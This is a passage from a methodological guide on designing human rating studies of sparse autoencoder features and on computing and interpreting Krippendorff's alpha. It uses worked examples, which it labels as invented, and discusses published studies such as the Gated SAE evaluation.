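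### Controls that show what a mark is worth

If raters give most features a 4 or 5, the features may be clear or the raters may be generous. Controls help distinguish between these explanations.

Studies usually compare SAE features with ordinary neurons. This comparison tests whether the SAE has improved on what the model already had, but neurons can't serve as a zero point for interpretability because some of them are interpretable. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features. A study that mixes the two on one dashboard may make neurons look less interpretable than they are.

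*Jumping Ahead* includes a harsher control, an untrained SAE with random weights. When a language model explained its latents and predicted their activations, the scores were much lower than for trained SAEs but clearly above zero on average. The researchers used this control only for the automated scores, but its latents would be just as useful with human raters.

The most direct test is a dashboard with no real pattern. To build one, researchers take ten examples from ten different features chosen at random, keep the highlights, and present the examples as a single feature. Any theme a rater finds there is a coincidence. The control dashboard should match the real ones in snippet length and activation strength. The study should also omit output effects from the control, or from every dashboard, because a real feature's effects would give the rater a real pattern to find.

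Suppose raters give at least a 4 to 80% of real features and to 15% of control dashboards (invented numbers). If they never miss a real pattern and pass patternless features as often as controls, the share *q* of features with a real pattern satisfies *q* + 0.15(1 − *q*) = 0.80, so *q* is about 76%. If raters had passed 40% of the controls, *q* would be only about 67%. This correction is rough, partly because the pass rate on a small set of controls is uncertain. Three passes out of twenty give a Wilson interval of 5% to 36%. The controls may also understate how often raters are fooled, because a real but muddled feature often has some weak theme, such as a shared language, that a random mixture lacks.

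Tian and colleagues came close to this design in their blinded check of texts against a latent's activating examples. They hid 24 further real examples and 16 texts written for some other latent among the texts being judged. People called 96% of the real examples "indistinguishable" or "closely related", and gave neither label to any of the 16 mismatched texts. This suggests the judges were paying attention, although zero out of 16 is still compatible with a true rate of 19%. Spotting one unrelated text among texts that belong together is also easier than recognising that ten texts have nothing in common.

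### The pilot

Before the main study, every rater should rate the same eight to ten spare features, including one or two control dashboards. The researchers then compare the raters' written descriptions and ratings. If two raters describe the same pattern but rate it differently, the wording of the scale is at fault. If they describe different patterns, the examples or instructions are more likely to be the problem.

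A pilot also catches software bugs, such as highlights that are off by one token, and shows how long a rating takes, which determines how many features the panel can rate. The main results exclude pilot features because the raters have discussed them and the researchers have adjusted the scale to suit them.

### More features or more raters?

Suppose five raters have time for 50 ratings each, 250 in all. They could rate 250 different features once, or 50 features five times. Let *N* be the total number of ratings and *k* the number of raters per feature. Leaving aside differences in general strictness, the standard error of the average mark is

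√((*k* × *F* + *E*) / *N*),

where *F* is how much features truly vary and *E* is how much raters vary on the same feature, both as variances. With invented values of 1 for *F* and 0.5 for *E*, one rater per feature gives a standard error of 0.08, and five raters per feature give 0.15. For estimating an average, new features are the better buy.

But a study with one rater per feature can't measure agreement between raters. Its ratings of individual features are also unreliable, which matters if the researchers want to discuss particular ones. And if all five raters happen to be lenient, the average will be too high however many features they rate.

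An overlap design gives up a little precision to measure agreement. All five raters rate a common set of 20 features, and each then rates 30 features that nobody else sees. The intervals below assume that 80% of features pass:

| Design for 250 ratings | Different features | 95% Wilson interval | Agreement measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 250 | 75% to 84% | Nothing |
| Partial overlap | 170 | 73% to 85% | 20 features |
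| Full overlap | 50 | 67% to 89% | 50 features |

Partial overlap between raters' lists barely widens the interval, although an agreement figure from 20 shared features will be quite uncertain. Each shared feature should count once in the percentage, for example by its median mark. The shared features should be drawn at random from the same population as the rest and scattered through each rater's list so that nobody takes extra care over them.

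When the main purpose is to validate an automated score, full overlap may be better because researchers can then compare the score with each person's ratings of the same features, as Liu and colleagues did.

Raters have to work alone if their agreement is to be measured. In the study by Kissane and colleagues, the two raters, both co-authors of the paper, inspected the features together. They set a high bar, looking for a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples and in a sample of weaker ones. But two people who reach a joint verdict produce only one rating, and their initial disagreements are lost.

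### Blinding, order and the plan for the analysis

Blinding means hiding from raters which method, layer or condition a feature comes from. Raters also shouldn't see automated scores or each other's marks. Researchers usually blind raters by replacing every feature's name with a random code, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* did for its model judges.

Raters can infer a feature's condition from clues other than the name. A feature numbered 150,000 can't come from an SAE with 131,072 latents. Negative activations suggest a neuron, since a standard SAE's latents are never negative. In the EnergyDPS study, an experienced rater might well have recognised the MACO images by their noisy artefacts. Researchers can remove some of these clues by rescaling activations and giving every dashboard the same layout. To test for remaining clues, they can ask raters at the end to guess which method each feature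 came from. If no clues remain and there are two equally common methods, about half the guesses should be right.

Each rater should get the features in a different random order, with all methods and controls mixed together. People become stricter or more careless as they go on, and a mediocre feature looks better after five bad ones. If every rater saw method A first, these effects would bias the comparison between methods. Repeating a few features late in the list shows how consistently each rater marks the same feature.

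The last step before rating starts is to write and date the analysis plan. It should state the main comparison, the passing score, how to treat "cannot tell" answers, the rules for excluding raters or features, and any subgroups to be tested. Without a plan, a study that covers three parts of the model, five layers and several possible cut-offs gives researchers dozens of chances to find a difference by luck.

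### The Gated SAE study

The 2024 study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues is a good example of careful design on a small budget. They had developed the Gated SAE, which changes how an SAE decides which latents are active. It reconstructed the model's activations better than a baseline SAE with the same number of active latents. The rating study was meant to test whether the change had made the latents harder to understand.

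Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The features came from three sites in each model: the attention layer outputs, the MLP layer outputs (MLP layers process each token separately), and the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add. The Pythia features covered five layers and the Gemma features four. For every combination of site and layer, each rater judged one randomly sampled feature from a Gated SAE and one from a baseline SAE, except for one Gemma rater who judged two of each. Each Pythia rater therefore judged 30 features, and each Gemma rater judged 24, apart from the one who judged 48.

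The raters saw the features in random order and weren't told the SAE type, site or layer. They had to decide whether there was an explanation of the feature's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples", then write it down and choose Yes, Maybe or No. Because of a debugging issue, however, the Gemma attention features were sent separately, so the raters knew which site those came from. They still didn't know which features were Gated, so this probably did little harm to the main comparison. The emphasis on the strongest examples is a bigger concern, since it may have raised the ratings for both SAE types and hidden differences between them at weaker activations.

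The researchers scored No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, and formed 171 pairs. Each pair held a Gated and a baseline feature with the same rater, model, site and layer. Suppose a lenient rater gives the two features Yes and Maybe, and a strict rater gives another pair Maybe and No. Both pairs have a difference of +1, so strictness cancels out. One feature in a pair may still be clearer than the other by luck, which pairing can't remove, so the study needed many pairs.

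| Pairs | Mean difference (Gated minus baseline) | 90% interval | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | .13 | 0 to .26 | .060 |
| MLP outputs | .40 | .18 to .63 | .003 |
| Attention outputs | .05 | −.16 to .26 | .47 |
| Residual stream | −.07 | −.28 to .12 | .59 |

The *p*-values come from a signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. A one-sided *p* of .060 means that if Gated features were no clearer than baseline ones, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time. The test was only for an advantage to Gated SAEs, and a two-sided test would give roughly .12. A conventional 95% interval would be wider than the 90% interval reported and would probably extend below zero.

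Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to baseline ones, but couldn't say for certain that the Gated features were better. This conclusion is fair for the overall figure, since an average advantage of .13 on a two-point range is small and a large disadvantage is unlikely. The conclusion is less secure for the residual stream, where the interval includes a disadvantage of .28.

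The MLP result is much stronger, and it accounts for nearly all of the overall difference. Its *p* is still only .009 after multiplying by three to allow for the three sites. But the paper presents the breakdown as further analysis, alongside tests for layers and raters, so a new study of MLP outputs would be a better basis for the claim.

The appendix also tests whether the raters differed from one another. On Gemma, their raw marks differed more than chance would easily explain (*p* = .03), while their Gated-minus-baseline differences did not (*p* = .76). We'd expect this if some raters were stricter than others and pairing cancelled out the strictness. On Pythia the pattern was reversed (*p* = .13 for the marks and .05 for the differences), so we can't assume that pairing always cancels out differences between raters.

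These tests don't measure agreement on a given feature. The counts allow for only one rater per feature, and the paper reports no agreement figure. When two raters' averages differ, one may be stricter or may have drawn less interpretable features. The follow-up in *Jumping Ahead* seems to have the same limitation. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for 405 ratings in all, and three types of SAE, including the Gated type, received similar ratings. *Jumping Ahead* reports a separate interval for each type instead of paired differences, which loses much of the benefit of having every rater judge every SAE.

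The Pythia study could have measured rater agreement without collecting more ratings. All five raters could have judged the same pair of features for five of the 15 combinations of site and layer, and each rater could have judged a different pair for the other ten. Ten features would then have ratings from all five raters. The study would have covered 55 different pairs instead of 75, or 110 features instead of 150, and the interval for the Pythia difference would have been at most about 17% wider.

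## Computing Krippendorff's alpha for a small panel

Once several raters have marked the same features, the researchers need to know how well they agree. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement after allowing for chance, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which people sort news articles, broadcasts and similar material into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

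α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, the average squared distance between two ratings of the same feature. *D*ₑ is the expected disagreement, the average squared distance between two ratings drawn at random from all the panel's ratings, regardless of feature. If the raters always agree, *D*ₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If two ratings of the same feature are as far apart on average as two drawn at random, alpha is 0, and the ratings carry no information about the features. Alpha can also fall below 0, for example when one rater has reversed the scale.

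### From ratings to a coincidence table

The following panel is invented. Three raters marked eight features from 1 to 5, and rater C gave no mark for F8.

| Feature | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Matching pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5–5: 3 | none |
| F2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5–5: 1 | 4–5: 1, 5–4: 1 |
| F3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4–4: 1 | 3–4: 1, 4–3: 1 |
| F4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2–2: 1 | 2–3: 1, 3–2: 1 |
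| F5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1–1: 1 | 1–2: 1, 2–1: 1 |
| F6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–1: 3 | none |
| F7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4–4: 1 | 4–5: 1, 5–4: 1 |
| F8 | 2 | 1 | – | none | 1–2: 1, 2–1: 1 |

The calculation uses only pairable ratings, which are ratings of features that at least two people rated. All 23 ratings in this table are pairable. If rater B had also skipped F8, rater A's 2 would be the only rating of that feature, and we would leave it out.

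The last two columns come from pairing every rating of a feature with every other rating, in both orders. F2 has three ratings, so it has six ordered pairs: two of 5 with 5, two of 5 with 4, and two of 4 with 5. Each pair gets a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of ratings the feature received. Each F2 pair has a weight of 1/2, so the six weights add up to 3. F8 has two ordered pairs, each with a weight of 1, so its weights add up to 2.

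With this weighting, a feature's pairs add up to its number of ratings. Without it, a feature with five ratings would contribute 20 pairs and a feature with two ratings would contribute 2, so the first would count ten times as much.

Adding up the pairs from all eight features gives the coincidence table:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
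| **2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 23 |

The diagonal contains the agreements. Each total is the number of times the panel used that mark, which provides a check on the arithmetic. The panel gave six 1s, four 2s, two 3s, five 4s and six 5s. The table doesn't record who gave which mark, so alpha treats the raters as interchangeable.

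Researchers can compute alpha without filling in missing ratings or dropping the features they belong to, but alpha doesn't correct for why a rating is missing. If rater C skipped F8 because it was confusing, the missing rating might have been far from the other two. The panel's interval alpha, explained below, is 0.90 without that rating. It would have been 0.91 if rater C had given F8 a 1, and 0.72 if the rating had been a 5. When a panel has many "cannot tell" answers on its hardest features, alpha will probably be too high.

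### Three kinds of distance

Both kinds of disagreement depend on how far apart we take two marks to be. Write *o*(*c*, *k*) for the entry in row *c* and column *k* of the coincidence table, *n*(*c*) for the total of mark *c*, *n* for the number of pairable ratings, and δ²(*c*, *k*) for the squared distance between two marks. Then

*D*ₒ = (1/*n*) × the sum of *o*(*c*, *k*) × δ²(*c*, *k*) over all cells

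*D*ₑ = (1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) × the sum of *n*(*c*) × *n*(*k*) × δ²(*c*, *k*) over all cells

The three versions of alpha that matter for rating scales differ only in the distance.

**Nominal** distance is for categories with no order. It is 0 if the marks are the same and 1 if they differ by any amount.

**Interval** distance is for scales with equal steps: δ²(*c*, *k*) = (*c* − *k*)².

**Ordinal** distance is for marks that have an order but perhaps not equal steps. To find it, add up the totals of all the marks from *c* to *k*, including both ends, then subtract half the total of each end mark, and square the result:

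δ²(*c*, *k*) = (*n*(*c*) + … + *n*(*k*) − (*n*(*c*) + *n*(*k*))/2)²

To find the distance between marks 2 and 5 in the invented table, add the totals for marks 2 through 5, which are 4, 2, 5 and 6, to get 17. Then subtract half of 4 and half of 6, or 5 altogether. The distance is 12, and its square is 144.

The coincidence table is symmetrical and its diagonal has a distance of zero, so it's enough to work with the ten pairs of different marks:

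| Marks | Coincidences | Product of totals | Nominal δ² | Ordinal δ² | Interval δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 24 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 64 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 30 | 1 | 132.25 | 9 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 36 | 1 | 289 | 16 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 42.25 | 4 |
| 2 and 5 | 0 | 24 | 1 | 144 | 9 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12.25 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 81 | 4 |
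| 4 and 5 | 2 | 30 | 1 | 30.25 | 1 |

Multiply the coincidences by the distances and add them up to get an observed sum. Do the same with the products of totals to get an expected sum. The formula for alpha then simplifies to

α = 1 − (*n* − 1) × observed sum / expected sum

where *n* − 1 is 22:

| Version | Observed sum | Expected sum | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 6 | 206 | 1 − 22 × 6 / 206 = 0.36 |
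| Ordinal | 131.75 | 22,114.5 | 1 − 22 × 131.75 / 22,114.5 = 0.87 |
| Interval | 6 | 1,310 | 1 − 22 × 6 / 1,310 = 0.90 |

The observed sum is 6 for both the nominal and the interval version because every disagreement in the table is exactly one point. The two versions differ in the expected sum. Two ratings drawn at random from this panel are often three or four points apart, but raters never differ by that much on the same feature, and only the interval and ordinal versions produce a higher alpha as a result.

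### Why the nominal version misleads here

The raters agree closely about which features are clear, but they don't always agree on whether a clear feature deserves a 4 or a 5. A reader who saw only the nominal alpha of 0.36 would wrongly think that they could barely tell a clear feature from a muddled one.

To see how much the nominal version misses, keep the ratings in the invented table but move the odd ones out to different features:

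| Feature | Original marks | Marks after the move |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 2, 5 |
| F3 | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| F4 | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 4, 2 |
| F5 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 5 |
| F7 | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 3, 4 |

F1, F6 and F8 are unchanged. The panel uses each mark as often as before and has the same number of mismatches, so nominal alpha is still 0.36. But one rater now gives a 5 to a feature that the other two rate 1. Ordinal alpha falls from 0.87 to 0.48 and interval alpha from 0.90 to 0.46.

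*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example with the same pattern. Five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, from 0 for a sure loser to 3 for a likely winner. Each article received three to five ratings, for a total of 159 out of a possible 200. Nominal alpha was 0.48, while ordinal and interval alpha were both 0.76. About 95% of the weighted disagreements in the coincidence table were between neighbouring ratings. Ordinal alpha was slightly higher than interval alpha this time (0.7598 against 0.7574), so neither is always higher.

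Nominal alpha is the right choice when the answers have no order, as when raters judge whether a pattern is about meaning, grammar or a particular token.

### Choosing between ordinal and interval

Ordinal distance is the difference between the average ranks of two ratings, so the distance between a 4 and a 5 depends on how many 4s and 5s the panel gave. When all 23 ratings are sorted from lowest to highest, the six 1s take ranks 1 to 6, with an average of 3.5, and the four 2s take ranks 7 to 10, with an average of 8.5. The average ranks for 3, 4 and 5 are 11.5, 15 and 20.5. The distance is therefore 5 between a 1 and a 2 but only 3 between a 2 and a 3.

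The scale gives the order of the scores but not the distances between them, so ordinal alpha measures the distance between two scores by how many of the panel's ratings a feature would pass in moving from one to the other. The panel gave few 2s and 3s and more 4s and 5s, so moving a feature from 2 to 3 changes its rank less than moving it from 4 to 5.

This also explains why ordinal alpha is a little lower than interval alpha for the invented panel. Four of the six weighted disagreements are at the crowded ends of the scale, between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5, where ordinal distances are larger than average.

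The drawback is that the distances change with the sample. Suppose the panel also rated ten very clear features and gave each one three 5s (invented, like the rest). There would be 36 ratings of 5, and the distance between a 4 and a 5 would grow from 5.5 to 20.5. The two 4–5 coincidences would make up 92% of the observed sum, compared with 46% before, even though the ratings of F2 and F7 were unchanged. Ordinal alpha would be 0.89 and interval alpha 0.94. Two studies that use the same scale can therefore measure disagreement with different distances, and this is more likely when each has only a few dozen features.

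The ordinal and interval versions of alpha also differ when a rating goes unused. Krippendorff includes an unused rank in his example to show that it adds nothing to the ordinal distance. If a panel never gives a 3, then 2 and 4 are neighbours in the ordinal version, but they are still two points apart in the interval version, where a disagreement between them counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

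Ordinal alpha is the safer choice for most feature ratings, because labels such as Yes, Maybe and No indicate an order and little more. Interval alpha is better for raw counts, such as the number of examples out of ten that fit a description. There is also an argument for reporting interval alpha whenever a paper compares average marks, because averaging already assumes equal steps between marks, and the agreement figure should rest on the same assumption as the result it supports.

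Before anyone sees the ratings, the analysis plan should specify which version of alpha to use. Reporting the other version as well takes little extra work. The two values are close here, so the choice made little difference. When they are far apart, the coincidence table usually shows which pair of marks is responsible.

### How alpha compares with other coefficients

Papers on feature interpretability use several other measures of agreement. The last column of this table shows the result of each measure for the invented panel. For measures that take only two raters, the column lists the results for A and B, A and C, and B and C, in that order.

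| Measure | What counts as disagreement | Raters | Gaps | Invented panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any difference | Two, or an average over pairs | Drops the incomplete pair | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | Any difference | Two | Drops the feature | 0.36, 0.64, 0.13 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Squared difference | Two | Drops the feature | 0.90, 0.94, 0.85 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any difference | Two or more | Drops the feature | 0.39 |
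| One-way intraclass correlation | Variation within a feature | Two or more | Allows them | 0.91 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | A different order | Two | Drops the feature | 0.86, 0.96, 0.85 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on the version | Two or more | Allows them | 0.36, 0.87 or 0.90 by version |

Researchers have extended some of these standard forms. For instance, the textbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data* generalises weighted kappa and related coefficients to three or more raters.

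Percent agreement doesn't correct for chance, so it can't replace alpha, but it's worth reporting alongside it. For the invented panel, within-one agreement (the share of rater pairs no more than a point apart) would be 100%, which is more informative than the 50% for exact agreement.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for chance, but it estimates chance agreement from how often each rater separately used each mark. Hayes and Krippendorff object that this raises the score when raters have different habits. Suppose two raters pass or fail ten features, and agree on three passes and three fails. If each rater is the lenient one in two of the four disagreements, kappa is 0.20. If the same rater is the lenient one in all four, kappa rises to 0.31, even though that rater is applying a lower standard. Alpha is 0.24 in both cases because it pools both raters' marks before estimating chance agreement.

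Liu and colleagues used weighted kappa for their two raters. With quadratic weights, it uses the same squared differences as interval alpha, so the two are often close. It would be awkward for a panel of five, which has ten pairs of raters and would need a separate kappa for each.

**Fleiss' kappa** allows more than two raters but treats all differences as equal, so it has the same fault as nominal alpha on a five-point scale. Its ordinary form also needs the same number of ratings for every feature, so F8 has to be dropped, which removes one of the panel's disagreements. On the other seven features, Fleiss' kappa is 0.39 and nominal alpha would be 0.42 instead of 0.36. Most of the gap between 0.39 and 0.42 comes from alpha's correction for small samples.

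**The intraclass correlation** is the statistic closest to interval alpha. It measures the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between features. Some versions ignore constant differences in how strictly raters score, so a paper should say which version it used. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, derives interval alpha from the one-way version, which counts those differences as disagreement. In that derivation, alpha is one minus the ratio of the variance within features to the total variance.

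Alpha and the intraclass correlation estimate the total variance slightly differently, and this matters in small tables. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient*, simulated normally distributed scores with a known level of agreement. With 16 items and 4 raters, the usual formula for alpha was up to 10% too low. The largest shortfall was about 15% with 8 items and 8 raters, and about 30% with 4 items and 16 raters. All three designs had 64 ratings, so the larger shortfalls came from spreading those ratings over fewer items. For tables with many more items than raters, Hughes recommends the usual estimator of the intraclass correlation instead. On the invented panel, switching makes very little difference (0.91 against 0.90).

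**Rank correlation** measures how closely raters agree on the order of features. If one rater gives four features 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, Spearman's correlation is 1, but interval alpha is 0.71 because the second rater always marks one point lower. Order may be all that matters when researchers check an automated score against human ratings, since the score is often on a different scale. But rank correlation is a poor check of whether two people use a rubric in the same way, because it can miss consistent differences in their marks.

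Short scales also produce many ties, which some formulas for rank correlation handle badly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, compared AI judges' scores for emotional-support conversations with people's ratings from 1 to 5. Spearman's correlation was about 0.40 by the shortcut formula, which assumes no ties and is therefore unsuitable for a five-point scale. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was only 0.15 after correction for ties. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation even without ties, so ties don't explain the whole gap.

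Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic from Krippendorff's, so readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "alpha". Hayes and Krippendorff point out that Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent raters are, so it can be high even when they don't agree. It may suit a study that uses only the panel's average rating for each feature.

Hayes and Krippendorff conclude that alpha, which Krippendorff developed, should be the standard measure. In a more cautious survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue that weighted coefficients like alpha may suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, but warn that the weights make the value even harder to interpret. For a small panel with an ordered scale and a few missing ratings, alpha is still the most convenient option, as long as researchers report which version they used.

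### Checking the software

There is no need to compute alpha by hand for a real study. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) lists packages for R, Python, SPSS and other software, and describes a free web page that computes alpha in the user's browser. It's still worth running an example with a known alpha first, because mistakes in the settings or data layout often produce a believable number instead of an error message.

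Krippendorff provides a suitable test, with four raters, twelve units and seven missing ratings:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Rater C | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Rater D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |

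The correct results are 0.743 for nominal, 0.815 for ordinal and 0.849 for interval alpha. The ratio version, for quantities with a true zero, gives 0.797 but is not useful for rating scales. An online guide, *Krippendorff’s Alpha*, reports the same nominal, ordinal and interval values from the R function kripp.alpha.

If the program gives a nominal alpha of 0.749, it has probably mistakenly counted rater B's rating of unit 12, which nobody else rated. That rating can't be paired with another, so only 40 of the 41 ratings should enter the calculation.

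If the ordinal result is 0.849, the program is treating the steps as equal and has computed interval alpha again. This mistake is easy to make because sources define "ordinal" differently. Hughes's 2021 article defines ordinal distance as the squared difference between equally spaced ranks, which is Krippendorff's interval formula, so a distance function written from that definition will produce interval alpha labelled as ordinal.

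The table can also be laid out the wrong way. kripp.alpha takes one row per rater, while Hughes's package takes one row per unit. If the rows and columns are swapped, the program treats each rater as a feature and measures agreement among the features. For the invented panel, this changes the interval alpha from 0.90 to −0.10. If a study has an alpha near zero but its coincidence table is full of near misses, its data may only need to be transposed.

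A last check is to leave out unit 6, which the four raters marked 1, 2, 3 and 4. Nominal alpha should rise from 0.743 to 0.857. In a real study, leaving out each feature in turn takes a few seconds and shows whether one confusing dashboard accounts for most of the panel's disagreement.

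## Interpreting alpha when there are few raters and features

The invented panel of three raters in the previous section had an ordinal alpha of 0.87 on only eight features. Suppose the raters also score a ninth feature, F9, as 1, 3 and 5. Ordinal alpha drops to 0.70, and interval alpha drops from 0.90 to 0.73. The raters never differ by more than a point on the other eight features, but F9 alone accounts for 63% of the weighted disagreement. A paper using this panel would report an ordinal alpha of 0.87 or 0.70 depending on whether its sample included F9.

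### Confidence intervals for alpha

A small study should therefore report a range for alpha as well as a single value. There is no simple formula for such a range, so researchers usually use a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample of features by resampling the ones they have. For the nine-feature panel, it works like this:

1. Draw nine features at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and keep all the ratings of a feature together.
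2. Compute alpha for the nine draws, including a new value for the expected disagreement.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

About 35% of the draws will miss F9 and 26% will include it more than once, so the resampled alphas will vary a lot.

A good 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of simulated studies. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 50 to 200 items, three to ten raters and two to five unordered categories. Bootstrap intervals made by resampling whole items came close to 95%, especially with 200 items, and did slightly worse with three raters than with five or ten. An older procedure of Krippendorff's resamples entries of the coincidence table instead and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Its intervals did much worse, typically containing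 the true value only 60% of the time with 100 items. A well-known macro for SAS and SPSS still used this procedure in 2016, so researchers should check which bootstrap their software uses.

Even the better method gives wide intervals at sample sizes that would be large for a feature study. In an example from Zapf and colleagues, four pathologists graded 50 breast cancer biopsies. Ordinal alpha for one four-level grade was 0.70, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.82.

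In the simulations mentioned earlier, which used 4 to 16 items, Hughes also found that bootstrap intervals were much too narrow, even when he recomputed the expected disagreement for each resample. Nine draws with replacement from nine features contain only about six different features on average, and the duplicates make the resampled table less varied than a new sample would be.

His alternative is a jackknife, which leaves out one feature at a time. For each reduced table, it computes the logarithm of the ratio of the variance between features to the variance within them. The more this number changes depending on which feature is left out, the wider the interval. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true value very close to 95% of the time. For the twelve-unit test data in the previous section, where nominal alpha was 0.743, the usual bootstrap gave an interval of 0.46 to 1.00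 and the jackknife gave 0.23 to 0.95.

The jackknife uses the standard estimator of the intraclass correlation, which is nearly the same as interval alpha. For the invented panel it gives:

| Features in the table | Estimate | 95% jackknife interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight | 0.91 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| Nine, including F9 | 0.75 | −0.13 to 0.98 |

With F9 included, the data are compatible with almost any level of agreement, even though the panel agrees well on the other eight features. Nine features are too few to tell whether disputed features like F9 make up 2% or 30% of the population, and alpha would be very different in those two cases.

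Hughes could check the intervals' coverage only for continuous scores, because categorical ratings have no well-defined true alpha. Applying his method to ratings from 1 to 5 is therefore a sensible extrapolation. The choice of method matters less in larger samples with strong agreement. For example, when two radiologists graded 47 liver scans from 1 to 5, the usual bootstrap gave an interval of 0.944 to 0.984 and the jackknife gave 0.933 to 0.983.

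### The raters are a sample too

Both methods vary the features and keep the raters fixed, so the interval shows how alpha might change if the same people rated other features, but not if other people rated them. No calculation can solve this with only two or three raters, because that is too few to estimate how much raters differ in general.

One study had enough raters to show how much agreement can depend on which raters are used. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see whether their wording went beyond the evidence. Seven language models classified each claim as describing a correlation, a causal effect or a mechanism. Ordinal alpha for all seven was 0.56, with a bootstrap interval of 0.48 to 0.62, but weighted kappa for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.71. Kappa and alpha aren't identical, but a study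 using only one of these pairs could easily have reported a value above or below that interval. Anthropic made both models in the pair with the highest agreement. Human raters might vary more or less than these models.

A study with three raters can report alpha for each pair. If the values are 0.82, 0.79 and 0.35, the overall alpha depends heavily on who took part, and adding raters would be more useful than adding features.

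Joshi and colleagues also resampled whole papers instead of single claims, because claims from the same paper tend to be similar. A study that rates several features from each of many SAEs should resample whole SAEs for the same reason.

### When nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5

Alpha can also be low when the raters hardly disagree. In this second invented panel, three raters mark eight features that all seem fairly clear:

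| Feature | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| G2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| G3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| G4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| G5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| G6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| G7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| G8 | 5 | 4 | – |

The raters give identical marks in 11 of the 22 pairs and differ by at most one point in the rest. Both figures are the same as for the first panel, before F9, but alpha is 0.00.

The observed disagreement is the same in both panels, with six weighted mismatches of one point each, but the disagreement expected by chance is much lower in the second. The first panel used the whole scale, so two of its ratings drawn at random were often three or four points apart. The second panel gave only twelve 4s and eleven 5s, so two random ratings can't differ by more than a point. In the formula for interval alpha, the expected sum falls from 1,310 to 132. The choice of alpha version doesn't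 affect the result for the second panel, because its ratings take only two values and there is only one distance between them.

This situation is called restricted range. The raters all thought the features were clear, giving them an average mark of 4.5, and an alpha of zero doesn't contradict that. It means that the ratings don't help to tell these features apart, so they don't support the claim that G1 is clearer than G6.

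Agreement figures can't show whether that average is deserved, but control dashboards with no pattern can help. If the panel had also rated two of these controls and scored them 1, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 1, the high marks for the real features would be much more believable.

Ordinal alpha for all ten dashboards would also jump to 0.56, and interval alpha to 0.88, although the raters would be no better at telling the real features apart. Researchers should therefore report alpha for the real features separately. Alpha always depends on the mix of features as well as the raters, as kappa did in the study by Liu and colleagues.

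Yes-or-no ratings have the same problem when one answer is rare. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, asked 37 professional raters whether chatbot messages showed various humanlike behaviours, with three raters for each message. Two of the behaviours make a useful comparison:

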